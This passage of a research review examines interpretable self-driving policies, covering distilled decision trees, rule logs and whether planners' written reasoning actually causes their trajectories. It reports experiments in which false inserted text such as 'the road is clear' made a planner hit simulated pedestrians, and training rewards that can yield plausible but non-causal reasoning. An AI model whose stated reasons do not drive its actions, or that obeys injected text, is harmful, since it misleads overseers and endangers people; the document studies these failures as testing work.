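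Making a soft tree crisp after training ruined its performance, most of all in lane keeping. The ICCTs performed similarly to the neural networks, with a few hundred times fewer parameters than the largest ones. Each ICCT has 16 leaves, so a path through it passes four questions and ends in a formula with two features. Paleja and colleagues also used an ICCT to control one of 14 small robots driving around a figure-8 in a physical demonstration.

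### Copying a network into a tree

If a good network already exists, distillation can turn it into a tree. In the simplest version, the network drives, a program records each state with the action the network chose, and a standard algorithm grows a tree that predicts the actions. *Agreement* is the share of new states in which the tree and the network choose the same action. (Many papers call this fidelity, but it compares outputs, whereas faithfulness concerns what produced them.)

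The weakness of this recipe is that the tree learns only from states that the network got into. Once the tree makes a small steering error, it may face a situation the network always avoided and have no idea what to do. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), deals with this by letting the tree drive during training. Saulières lists it among 17 works that fit a decision tree to an opaque policy. It works as follows:

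1. The network drives, and VIPER records the states and the network's actions.
2. VIPER gives each state s a weight, the gap between the network's best and worst Q values there:

$$\ell(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

3. It draws a sample of states in proportion to their weights and trains a tree on the sample.
4. The tree drives. VIPER records the states it gets into, and labels each with the action the network would have chosen.
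5. VIPER adds these to the record and repeats from step 2 for a set number of rounds. It then keeps the tree that performs best.

The weights concentrate the tree's limited number of questions on the states where the choice of action matters most. Suppose that slowing down at the right turn is worth 8 and carrying on is worth −40, while the best and worst actions on an empty road are worth 8 and 7.5. The right turn has a weight of 48 and the empty road 0.5, so the right turn is 96 times as likely to enter the sample.

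Steps 4 and 5 come from an older imitation method called DAgger, which Paleja and colleagues tested without VIPER's weights. In lane keeping, a 256-leaf tree trained only on the network's own drives scored −359.0. A 16-leaf tree trained with DAgger scored 395.2, compared with 478.2 for the network it copied. On the multi-lane ring, DAgger raised the score from 503.2 to 1,249.4. It did not improve the score on the single-lane ring, where the tree trained without DAgger was already as good as the network.

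Published agreement figures come mostly from outside driving. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree with 100 leaves to imitate a PPO policy, and the tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. A forest of 100 much larger trees did so in only 63.3%, so adding size doesn't necessarily help. If a driving policy made five decisions a second, 78.3% agreement would mean about one disagreement every second. Most might be harmless, such as braking slightly later, but in each one the tree's path would lead to an action the network didn't choose.

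High agreement doesn't guarantee good performance either. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a copy of a network that played the video game *MsPacman* had 82.9% agreement but played badly, while a tree copied from a *RoadRunner* network had 54.7% agreement and slightly outscored the original. Agreement counts every state equally, so a copy can agree almost everywhere and still fail in the few states that decide the game. VIPER's weights address this problem.

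*Mental Model Alignment* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) copies networks into *behaviour trees*, which resemble a plan more than a list of questions. A *sequence* node carries out its parts in order and fails if any part fails. A *selector* node tries its options in order until one succeeds. A behaviour tree for the right turn could try "turn now" first and switch to "wait for the pedestrian" if that fails.

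The method looks for subgoals in recordings of the network. A second network, called an autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct these recordings. The method then hides one moment at a time and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. The moment that worsens it most when hidden becomes a subgoal, and the method splits the recordings into those that contain it (Plan A) and those that don't (Plan B). It splits each group again in the same way, down to a maximum depth, which produces a tree. Finally, it prunes the tree for as long as the tree still scores well enough against the recordings.

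Wan and colleagues measure agreement as *coverage*:

$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{\sum_i \delta^{\,i-1} e^{-d(\pi,\tau_i)}}{\sum_i \delta^{\,i-1}}$$

Here d is the distance between the tree's actions and those in recording τᵢ. The recordings are ordered from highest return to lowest, and δ is below 1, so the network's best games count most. Their trees had higher coverage than three alternatives in all six Atari games they tested, with the biggest differences in the harder games. However, the definition of d is flawed because it uses a log-sum-exp function to combine the distances at individual moments, which gives log 20 instead of 0 for 20 perfect matches. Under this definition, a perfect copy of a 20-step recording would have a coverage of 5%, so the results were presumably calculated somewhat differently.

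Two features of the method would matter for driving. The condition for a subgoal is a recorded state, so a person still has to look at it and decide whether it means, for example, "gap in traffic". Wan and colleagues say that pruning preserves backup plans, but they give Plan B, which protects the pedestrian in the right-turn example, a higher priority for deletion than Plan A.

### Hard cases for the definition

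When two rules match and chance decides between them, the log can still be complete if it records the probabilities and the draw, but it explains the decision less well. With *yield* at 0.80, "the car yielded because of the pedestrian" is true of this run, but the same scene would have produced a path to *proceed* in one run out of five. A reader who sees only the winning rule will probably overestimate how consistently the policy follows it. Ties weaken the explanation in a similar way. Irfan and colleagues' agent resolves exact ties by taking whichever action comes first in a fixed list, which happened in 4 of the 47 decisions. An accurate path for those decisions would end by stating that the action was chosen because it came first in the list.

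In Yang and colleagues' rule ensembles, every matching rule adds its weight to the value of an action, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. For example, slowing down might get 5 for a person on the crosswalk and −2 for a car close behind, for a total of 3, while carrying on gets 1 for the green light. The record is complete, but because the weights are summed, the order of the rules makes no difference, so it is best treated as a path with one step. A reader can still find out which rules were decisive by removing each in turn. Without the rule for the person, slowing down falls to −2 and the policy would carry on instead.

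One path can also lead to different actions. With the leaf formula *acceleration = 0.5 × distance − 5*, the car brakes gently (−1.5 m/s²) for a pedestrian at 7 m and hard (−4 m/s²) for one at 2 m, although both scenes follow the same branch. The path is complete only if it includes the formula and the distance. If it ends in "slow down" and an opaque controller then picks the brake pressure, it might explain why the car braked, but not why it braked hard enough for a passenger to hit her head.

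Some paths are too long to read. In Salvucci's driver model, each rule takes 50 milliseconds to fire, so a six-second right turn could involve 120 firings. Most of them are irrelevant to any given action. A program could trace back from the brake command and keep every step it depended on, much as Soar does when it forms a new rule. If dozens of steps remained, the reader would need a summary, which would fail the replay test because it omits steps.

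Each path through a decision tree may be short even when the whole policy is very large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees of depth 15 with about 1,800 questions each. Any single decision takes at most 15 of these, and often several concern the same feature and can be merged, so "below 20 m, below 12 m, below 8 m" becomes "below 8 m". Someone investigating one crash can manage a path of that length, but the full tree is too large to follow for someone who wants to know everything the car might do. Methods such as the one in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) therefore prune the tree after copying the policy into it.

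The most serious errors occur before the path begins. Chen and colleagues describe a collision at an intersection where the mask didn't show the other vehicle at all. In another collision, the mask showed a vehicle in its own lane when it was partly in the agent's. A rule-based policy given the same faulty scenes would log "no vehicle ahead, so continue", and every step would replay correctly. Because the definition starts the path from the perceived scene, a perfect path can end in a crash. Investigators would have to use the raw sensor recordings to compare s₀ with the real scene. NL2CA's experiment avoided this problem by giving its rules exact annotations.

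### Whether readability costs performance

Paleja and colleagues report that ICCTs equal or outperform neural networks, by up to 33% in driving. The 33% figure comes from comparing the best tree on the multi-lane ring with the average of three network sizes, two of which performed poorly. Against the best network, the gain is about 3%, which is still several standard errors and probably real. The trees and the best networks performed about equally on the single-lane ring and the figure-8, and the large network was slightly ahead in lane keeping.

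Simplifying the trees lowered scores more clearly in *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft. Trees with eight leaves scored 190.1 with one feature per leaf, 258.4 with two and 300.5 with all eight, while the large network scored 298.5. A score above 200 counts as a successful landing, so the tree with one feature per leaf, the easiest to read, fell just short.

Paleja and colleagues also built a simulation of a stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan, where the car joins from one ramp and leaves by another. The simulator prevents actual crashes, so braking harder than 10 m/s² counts as a collision. The best tree had four leaves and 49 parameters. It earned a higher return than any of the networks, with no collisions and no unsafe lane changes in ten test drives. The largest network, with 71,426 parameters, had one collision. But a tree of the same depth as the best one, with one feature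 per leaf, attempted 30 unsafe lane changes in its ten drives, more than any other policy. This tree was unsafe despite being readable, though its readability should at least make the fault easier to find.

A network with 46 parameters performed nearly as well as the best tree, so parameter count is a poor measure of readability. On a simulated Interstate 280, a tree with two leaves beat all the networks. Its reasoning path consists of one test and a formula, which suggests that the task didn't require much reasoning.

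Results from other domains are similar. Yang and colleagues report that rule ensembles match or exceed standard methods, including PPO, in seven classic test problems. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that kept the 100% success rate of the network it copied. Wan and colleagues' behaviour trees scored close to the original networks in most games. In *Boxing*, the hardest, they scored 70.9 against the network's 74.8, while an ordinary decision tree scored 47.1. A readable format therefore seems to reduce performance only slightly if it suits the task.

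However, the driving trees all received a structured description of the scene. On Interstate 94, the input was 19 numbers, such as the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. A tree tests one number at a time, which works well when the number is the distance to a pedestrian but hardly at all when it is the brightness of one pixel. The physics-aware distillation paper proposes splitting the work between a network for perception and a tree for planning the car's path. The comparisons support only the use of a tree for planning. Chen and colleagues' agent drove from camera and lidar images, but it has no reasoning path.

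## Faithfulness: whether the stated reasons produced the action

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reasoning path produced the action. If the path caused the car to brake, then had the stated reasons been different and nothing else changed, the action should have changed to match. Replaying a path can yield the right action even if the path didn't cause the car to take it.

Suppose a planner approaches the right turn, writes "a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, so slow down", and the car slows down. The sentence is *plausible* if a passenger finds it convincing. It is *accurate about the scene* if there is a pedestrian on the crosswalk. The stated plan and the motion *agree* because the car slowed down. All of this could be true even if the network that moved the car had responded only to the walk signal, in which case the sentence would be unfaithful. A sentence can also be faithful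 but inaccurate, as when the planner writes about a pedestrian who isn't there and that text makes the car brake.

An explanation can correctly name an object in the scene and still be wrong about whether it matters. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a car approaching a green light, with a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a parked car on the right. The light is labelled *active*, because the car would behave differently without it. The pedestrian is *dormant*, because she doesn't constrain the car now but would if she stepped out. The parked car is a *distractor*, so a planner that cites it as the reason for slowing down has named something present but irrelevant. These labels describe what matters to the recorded drive, though, and a network could classify all three objects correctly and still base its own driving on something else.

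### Whether rules are faithful by construction

A person can explain any decision of a rule-based policy by looking at its rules, as Saulières notes. For a production system such as NL2CA, this suggests an argument that the log is faithful by construction:

1. The policy computes the action only from the rules that fired.
2. The log records all of those rules.
3. The symbols in the rules mean what they say.

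If all of this is true, the log can't be an explanation invented afterwards, because its steps are the computation that produced the action. No comparable argument exists for a network that writes its reasons in English. However, each of these premises can be false in a car.

The claim that only the fired rules determine the action is weakest when a separate low-level controller carries out the rules' commands. Suppose the *yield* rule produces the command "brake" and a neural network converts it into pedal pressure. If the network receives only the command and the car's speed, the log is still faithful about the decision to brake, but it doesn't explain how hard the car brakes. If the network also receives camera images, it could brake hard for a cyclist whom no rule mentions, and a reader of the log would attribute all of the braking to the pedestrian. A defender of the claim can limit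 it to the decision, or replace the network with a readable formula and add that to the reasoning path. Limiting the claim is reasonable as long as the controller receives no data about the street, because with such data it may also be making decisions.

When a rule is selected at random from those that match, a list of fired rules is an incomplete explanation unless the log also records the random draw. In the earlier example of a log, a draw of 0.37 selected *yield* over *proceed*. If the pedestrian is removed and the draw stays the same, *yield* no longer matches and the car proceeds, so the pedestrian did cause the braking in this run. Over many runs, her presence raises the probability of yielding from 0 to 0.80. Because both rules matched, the only recorded reasons for yielding *rather than* proceeding are the utilities and the draw.

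The assumption about symbols is the weakest. In a real car, a neural network has to set "pedestrian crossing" to true or false from camera images. Suppose this network, like one of the driving networks described earlier, learned to respond to the walk signal instead of the pedestrian. When somebody crosses against the signal, the symbol stays false, *proceed* fires, and the log records an empty crosswalk. The policy looks readable because its rules are, but its perception is still opaque. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* that systems combining neural perception with symbolic logic still faced the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get connected to the things they stand for.

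Defenders can answer that the log faithfully records a decision based on bad information, because the reasoning path starts from the scene as the car perceived it. This is right for occasional errors, such as mistaking a plastic bag for a pedestrian, and the log then helps by showing that the fault lies in perception. The answer is less convincing when the error is systematic. If the pedestrian symbol tracks the signal rather than the pedestrian, "the car yielded because a pedestrian was crossing" misstates the cause even when a pedestrian was crossing. Engineers can at least test a single symbol on labelled images, which is easier than testing a whole driving network. The test should include images in which the signal doesn't match whether a pedestrian is crossing.

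*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) tries to extend the guarantee to a language-model planner. A rule-based planner drives, and the language model trains on reasoning text taken from that planner's internal record of active constraints, candidate trajectories, safety checks and scores. The paper calls this reasoning "action-bearing by construction", which is a fair description of the training examples but not necessarily of the trained model's output. The rule-based planner is deterministic, so its trajectory depends only on the scene. The language model could therefore learn to predict the trajectory directly from the scene and to produce the matching text as a separate skill, in which case the text would be unfaithful.

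### Tests for any system

When the design doesn't guarantee faithfulness, researchers can change one input to the decision, hold the rest fixed and see whether the action changes.

| Test | In the right-turn scene | If the action changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a step | Replace "a pedestrian is on the crosswalk" with "the crosswalk is empty" | The content of the text influences the car | Other inputs outweigh the text here |
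| Remove the reasoning | Delete the text before the planner produces a trajectory | The planner needs some text, perhaps not this text | The other inputs are sufficient |
| Swap the reasoning | Insert "speed up to follow the car ahead" from another scene | Text can steer the car even when it doesn't fit the scene | Other inputs outweigh the text here |
| Blank the image | Black out the cameras and keep the text | The images influence the car | The text or the car's recent motion is sufficient |

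The same tests work on rules. An engineer could delete "possible conflict" from the working memory of a production system and check whether the car still yields. If it does, some other rule or the controller is causing it to yield.

Removing the text doesn't always reveal whether it influences the planner. If the images show a pedestrian and the text mentions her, either one might be enough to make the car slow down. Deleting the text then changes nothing, even in a planner that would follow the text if the two disagreed. Text that contradicts the images is better at exposing this influence, but a network may react to unfamiliar wording regardless of its meaning.

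Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, deal with wording by subtracting the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For a scene s and an edit T, they calculate

$$\Delta_T(s) = D\big(a_T(s),\, a_{\mathrm{self}}(s)\big) - D\big(a_{\mathrm{para}}(s),\, a_{\mathrm{self}}(s)\big)$$

Here a_self is the trajectory the planner produces from its own text, a_T from the edited text, and a_para from the paraphrase. D is the average distance between corresponding points on two trajectories. If the edit "the crosswalk is empty" moves the planned path by 0.9 m and the paraphrase "someone is on the crosswalk" moves it by 0.3 m, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 m.

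*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the procedure itself by feeding the planner's own text back in unchanged. This should make no difference, and it made none in any of the 24 experiments.

### What happened when researchers intervened

The simplest experiments remove the images and examine the text the model still produces. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, which tests vision-language models on 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions about driving in 17 settings, including clean images, corrupted images and no images. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) summarizes the finding that the models often give plausible answers without proper visual grounding. Part of the explanation is that "going straight" is the correct answer to about 78.6% of the behaviour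 questions in one of the datasets, so a model can score well on them without seeing the images. In the right-turn scene, a model might mention a pedestrian only because crosswalks often have one. DriveBench tests the models' answers but doesn't show whether a trajectory depends on them.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared the trajectories of planners trained with and without written reasoning, images, and information supplied as text in the prompt. Planning stayed strong without the reasoning or the images but got worse without the supplied text. The researchers hypothesize that planners learn to use the supplied text as a shortcut, while their reasoning is a by-product. When the researchers falsified the supplied text for GPT-4o, a much larger model, it described the scene correctly, but its trajectory followed the false information. As Manalu and colleagues point out, comparing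 planners trained in different ways can't show whether a particular planner uses its text in a particular scene.

Manalu and colleagues therefore intervened on four trained vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models that also output a trajectory. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 recorded real-world events from PhysicalAI-AV. They deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. They also changed the stated decision by swapping in a sentence from another scene, having a language model rewrite the decision, or negating it with a template. The table gives the average trajectory change in metres beyond the effect of a paraphrase, next to the change from blanking the cameras.

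| Model (dataset) | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION (DriveLM) | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
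| Alpamayo-1.5 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION need text, but its content has little effect on their output. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the text made no more difference than rewording it, while every change of meaning moved the trajectory by about half a metre or more. One would expect this from a planner whose images and text usually agree, since the images can replace missing text but false text can still divert the car.

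Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling is weak. Of the changes of meaning, rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision had the largest effect, but this was only 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Their conclusion seems too harsh for Alpamayo-1.5. Blanking every camera is an extreme intervention, and rewriting the decision moved the end of the trajectory by 2.09 m, which could make a car stop on a crosswalk instead of before it.

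After a planner named an object as its reason, they also erased that object from the camera frames and ran the planner again. The new text never mentioned the erased object, so the text depends on the images. But the trajectory didn't always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, its new text described a nudge to the left because of another vehicle, but its trajectory stayed about the same.

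Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION and both Alpamayo models in CARLA. They took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. In 81.9% of steps, it shortened the distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds, by 0.437 m on average. The text's meaning does not explain this effect, because the same words in random order shortened the distance by 0.429 m, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.846 m.

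Alpamayo-1.5's plans changed with the meaning of the inserted text. On the same road, inserting a text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to travel in the next two seconds by 0.346 m, and a text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.083 m. When a text about a stopped car was inserted continuously, the vehicle travelled 20.1 m less than normal over 5.9 seconds.

The researchers then put obstacles in the simulated road and repeatedly inserted text saying the road was clear. The vehicle always stopped without the false text, but with it the vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane. Nguyen and colleagues infer that text can override the images when an obstacle is visually inconspicuous. The contrast between the pedestrian and car results supports this, but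 the difference between four crashes and three for the two pedestrian positions doesn't.

Chembu and colleagues got a conflicting result for the same model, Alpamayo-1.5. In one scene, they replaced its text with reasons for mutually inconsistent behaviours, and its trajectory did not change, even when they masked parts of its input. One scene is weaker evidence than averages over hundreds, and the results may be compatible if the text's influence varies with the scene. Both Alpamayo models learned from real footage, so CARLA's images were unfamiliar to them. Nguyen and colleagues say this probably weakened the images' influence and made their own figures upper bounds. Manalu and colleagues' figures are probably the best guide to the model's typical behaviour because they come from real footage of the kind it was built for.

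Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = −0.1) between accuracy on questions about causes in a scene and error in the predicted trajectory. This is weak evidence, because with so few models the 95% interval for r runs from about −0.62 to 0.48, and a fairly strong relationship in either direction remains possible. Even a perfect correlation across models wouldn't show that any one model's trajectory came from its reasoning.

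### Agreement without influence

Developers can measure agreement between text and motion without intervening, but agreement does not show that the text produced the motion. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold speed was compatible with the commanded motion. When a pedestrian was crossing within 10 m, ORION's text and motion agreed 92% of the time, compared with 47% for Alpamayo-1.5. However, ORION's text worked equally well with the words shuffled, so its text and motion probably agree because both respond to the same images. Much of Alpamayo-1.5's disagreement arises because the text still says to slow down after the car has already slowed to a crawl.

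Manalu and colleagues found a similar split in steering. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the side its text had named in 187 of 202 scenes, although changing the text hardly changed the trajectory. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the trajectory. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory ended on the named side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance.

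That figure may understate the agreement because the test uses only the trajectory's endpoint. A car that nudges left around a truck on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. But AutoVLA's high agreement can't make up for its small response to changes in meaning.

### Whether rewarding consistency makes reasoning causal

If text and motion disagree, an obvious remedy is to reward agreement. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a program that converts the planned trajectory into simple labels, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The consistency reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't interpret the text.

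Before reinforcement learning, a small version of the model had a consistency score of 0.62. A reward for the quality of the reasoning, which another language model graded from 0 to 5 against a reference text, raised the average grade from 3.1 to 4.5 but lowered consistency to 0.53. The model's reasons had become more plausible but matched its driving less often. Adding the consistency reward raised consistency to 0.85 without lowering the grade, and reduced the average distance between the model's trajectories and the recorded ones from 2.12 m to 1.92 m.

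*Alpamayo-R1* presents its reward for matching the reasoning text and the trajectory as making actions follow the reasoning. Let x be the images and the car's recent motion, c = f(x) the text, and a = g(x, c) the trajectory. Training can increase the match between c and a by making g depend more on c, so that the text influences the trajectory, or by making f better at predicting what g will do anyway, so that the text is an accurate forecast with no influence. Both earn the same reward, so the score alone can't show whether actions follow the reasoning. Replacing c while holding x fixed distinguishes the two cases, because the trajectory won't change if the text is only a forecast.

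*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part of Alpamayo that produces the trajectory has access to the stored representations of the images, the car's past motion and the prompt, as well as the reasoning. It can therefore produce a trajectory with or without relying on the reasoning.

NVIDIA applied reinforcement learning to Alpamayo-1.5 but not to the released version of Alpamayo-R1, so comparing the two is an indirect test of whether reinforcement learning makes the text more influential. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, inserted text had three to five times as much effect on Alpamayo-1.5 as on Alpamayo-R1. Manalu and colleagues found that swapping the text had almost seven times as much effect on Alpamayo-1.5, and negating it about six times as much, but rewriting it had only 1.3 times as much. These results suggest that reinforcement learning did make the text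 more influential.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the reward. Manalu and colleagues write that the two models differ only in this last stage of training, but Nguyen and colleagues write that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. Agreement on left and right, which the reward should improve most directly, was no better in Alpamayo-1.5 (46%) than in Alpamayo-R1 (49%). A convincing experiment would train two models that differ only in the consistency reward and then edit their text.

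Training a model for driving may also reduce its accuracy on causal questions. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with the general-purpose models they were built from, and found that Alpamayo-1.5 lost the most accuracy on causal questions, 33.7 percentage points. They blame rewards that tie reasoning to familiar trajectories, but four pairs of models are weak evidence for that explanation. The researchers also counted unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the loss may come from formatting.

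*Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) uses a stricter format. The planner writes its reasoning in machine-readable fields, and a rule-based check rewards it when the fields match the final meta-action. The phrase "verifiable reasoning-action consistency" in the paper's full title means that a program can check this match, not that anyone has verified that the reasoning caused the action. The paper reports a logical consistency score of 98.5% from a manual audit of 195 scenes, but the audit covered the generated annotations, not the causes of the planner's decisions. In scenes that look simple, the planner skips the reasoning and outputs a meta-action directly.

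*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets out what a causal guarantee would require. It distinguishes *behavioural* faithfulness, which researchers can assess by reading the text, from *mechanistic* faithfulness, which requires interventions. In the ideal case, each step depends only on the one before it:

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_K,a \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\;\prod_{k=2}^{K} p(z_k \mid z_{k-1})\; p(a \mid z_K)$$

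Here o is the observation, z₁ to z_K are the reasoning steps and a is the action. The action does not depend directly on the images, so the pedestrian can affect the braking only through the text. The paper derives a necessary condition for mechanistic faithfulness and uses a relaxed version as a reward. This tests faithfulness more directly than checking whether labels match, but a system can satisfy a necessary condition without being faithful.

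A developer could instead force the trajectory to depend on the text by removing the trajectory generator's direct access to the images. The text would then have to contain everything relevant to the action, including the pedestrian's distance and walking speed, and any omission or error would directly affect the braking. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness, because the more closely the action follows the text, the more harm a false statement such as "the road is clear" can do. Production rules carry the same risk. If perception wrongly sets "pedestrian crossing" to false, a policy that acts only on its symbols has no other input from which to detect the pedestrian.

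## Human-likeness and what people understand from explanations

Faithful explanations help only if people can understand them. One argument for cognitive models is that their explanations should be easy to understand because the models reason as people do. However, a driving policy can be human-like, understandable or safe without being either of the other two, so human-likeness doesn't guarantee safety, even though people drive without crashing most of the time.

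### Human-like, readable or safe

A neural network that perfectly copied the drivers in NL2CA's highway scene would get the best possible score for human-likeness on Deng and colleagues' divergence measure. But it would fail in nearly half of its trials, as those drivers did, and its decisions would come without explanations.

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes an opaque planner from the self-driving company Motional. The planner was trained on 80 hours of expert driving to score trajectories higher when they resembled a human driver's. The training used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded behaviour. The planner was competitive on a simulation benchmark, but in real-car tests with a cyclist it chose trajectories that would have ended in a collision. No ordinary driver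 would do that on purpose, so the planner was human-like only on average.

Paleja and colleagues' decision tree for highway driving, with one feature per leaf, was readable but made frequent unsafe lane changes, which were presumably not very human-like.

The nearest example of safety without the other two properties is in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* by Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026). They trained a neural network to drive comfortably on a simulated city street by controlling only the car's speed. It had no collisions in 25 test drives, but its average headway, the time it would take to reach the position of the car in front, was 6.4 seconds. Its reward is based partly on a distribution of human headways, in which 1 to 2 seconds is typical and only about one in 1,900 is 6.4 seconds or longer. The average may exaggerate the difference, because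 headway is distance divided by speed and becomes very large when a car has nearly stopped. The evidence that the network is safe is also limited, since 25 drives without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 11% per drive (at 95% confidence).

### Whether a shared form of thought helps

The argument for cognitive models starts from the idea that drivers decide in steps, such as noticing a pedestrian, forming the goal of yielding, and then braking. If the model has the same steps, people should be able to follow its explanation as easily as a human driver's.

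This is plausible for giving way or overtaking, but less so for steering, since few drivers would recognize Salvucci's equation as their own reasoning. The model's steps also have to be right, and the readable rules in Salvucci's model are less well supported than the rest of it.

The argument also depends on people wanting the same kind of explanation from a car as from a person. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) distinguishes causal explanations from explanations by purpose. In the right-turn scene, a causal explanation would be "if there had been no pedestrian, the car would not have stopped", and an explanation by purpose would be "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrian". The paper predicts that people who think of cars as agents may not be satisfied with the causal explanation.

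Production rules fall between the two. A rule such as *yield* can include the goal of turning right, but not the injury that yielding prevents. In NL2CA, a learned utility replaces that reason. Soar can do better when it simulates the result of each option in a substate, because the record then includes the consequence.

Even if people find the explanation natural, it may only make the car's behaviour sound reasonable. A better test is whether they can predict what the car will do. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, tested this with 231 people recruited online. Each participant got one of four explanations of the same policy for a car on a simulated highway:

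- a decision tree
- a program made of IF-ELSE statements
- a text generated from the tree with a template
- a simplified version of the text with a clearer layout

Participants watched four eight-second clips, chose the car's next actions from five options, and rated their confidence from 0.2 to 1. They did this first without the explanation and then with it. The score for improvement is

$$\mathrm{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\mathrm{after}}\,\delta_i^{\mathrm{after}} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\mathrm{before}}\,\delta_i^{\mathrm{before}}$$

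where c is the confidence and δ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Someone who changes a wrong answer with confidence 0.4 into a correct one with confidence 0.8 gains 1.2 points.

Participants did best with the tree, answering about 1.1 more of the four questions correctly than with the template text and 1.3 more than with the simplified text. Improvement scores were 2.5 points higher with the tree, and 1.4 points higher with the program, than with the simplified text. Yet participants rated the simplified text more useful than either the tree or the program, and they found the program the hardest to use. The tree's advantage over the simplified text was smaller among people with little computer science experience, and only 46 participants had any such experience.

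These results count somewhat against the argument for cognitive models. The simplified text was closest to how a person would explain her driving, and people liked it but learned less from it. Production rules, which look most like the written program, helped with prediction but were unpopular. This evidence is indirect, because each format described the whole policy, whereas a reasoning path covers a single decision.

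None of the four formats came from a cognitive model, and neither did the explanations in Kenny and colleagues' experiments. So these studies don't show whether a cognitive model's explanations are easier to follow than other readable ones. To test this directly, researchers could show some people one policy's ACT-R log and others a decision tree with the same content, then ask both groups to predict the car's next action.

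### Named concepts in a real car's planner

Kenny and colleagues made Motional's planner easier to interpret by adding a Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). The work appeared in *Nature* on 2 September 2026, according to Tomov's *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) and MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. Tomov works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors. The 2024 preprint describes the method in detail.

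The original planner receives a list of road users, a map and a route from the perception system. One network proposes several trajectories. Another combines each trajectory τᵢ with a summary h of the scene to produce a set of numbers zᵢ. A final layer turns these numbers into a score, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest score. CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new ones:

$$z_i = E(h, \tau_i), \qquad c_i = C(z_i), \qquad r'_i = R'(c_i)$$

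The classifier C assigns values to named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The new scoring layer R′ takes only these values as input. Kenny and colleagues trained the classifier on labelled scenes and trained the scoring layer to choose the same trajectories as the original planner. They left the rest of the network unchanged.

Suppose R′ multiplies the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" by 5, and two trajectories have equal values for every other concept. If the braking trajectory gets 0.9 for this concept and the one that carries on gets 0.1, their scores are 4.5 and 0.5, and the car brakes. If the two values were swapped, the car would carry on. Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the concept values determine which trajectory the car follows. This is an advantage over a language model that writes its reasons alongside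 the planner, although the concepts explain only the choice among the proposed trajectories, not why the planner proposed them.

The concept names are less reliable than the design suggests. On new data, the classifier's average recall was 77% and its average precision was 23%, so it found most instances of a concept, but fewer than a quarter of its detections were correct. Yet the car's driving scores changed by less than 1%. If the values carried only the information in their names, such frequent errors should have affected the driving more. The values probably also carry other information about the trajectories, because training required them to reproduce the original planner's choices.

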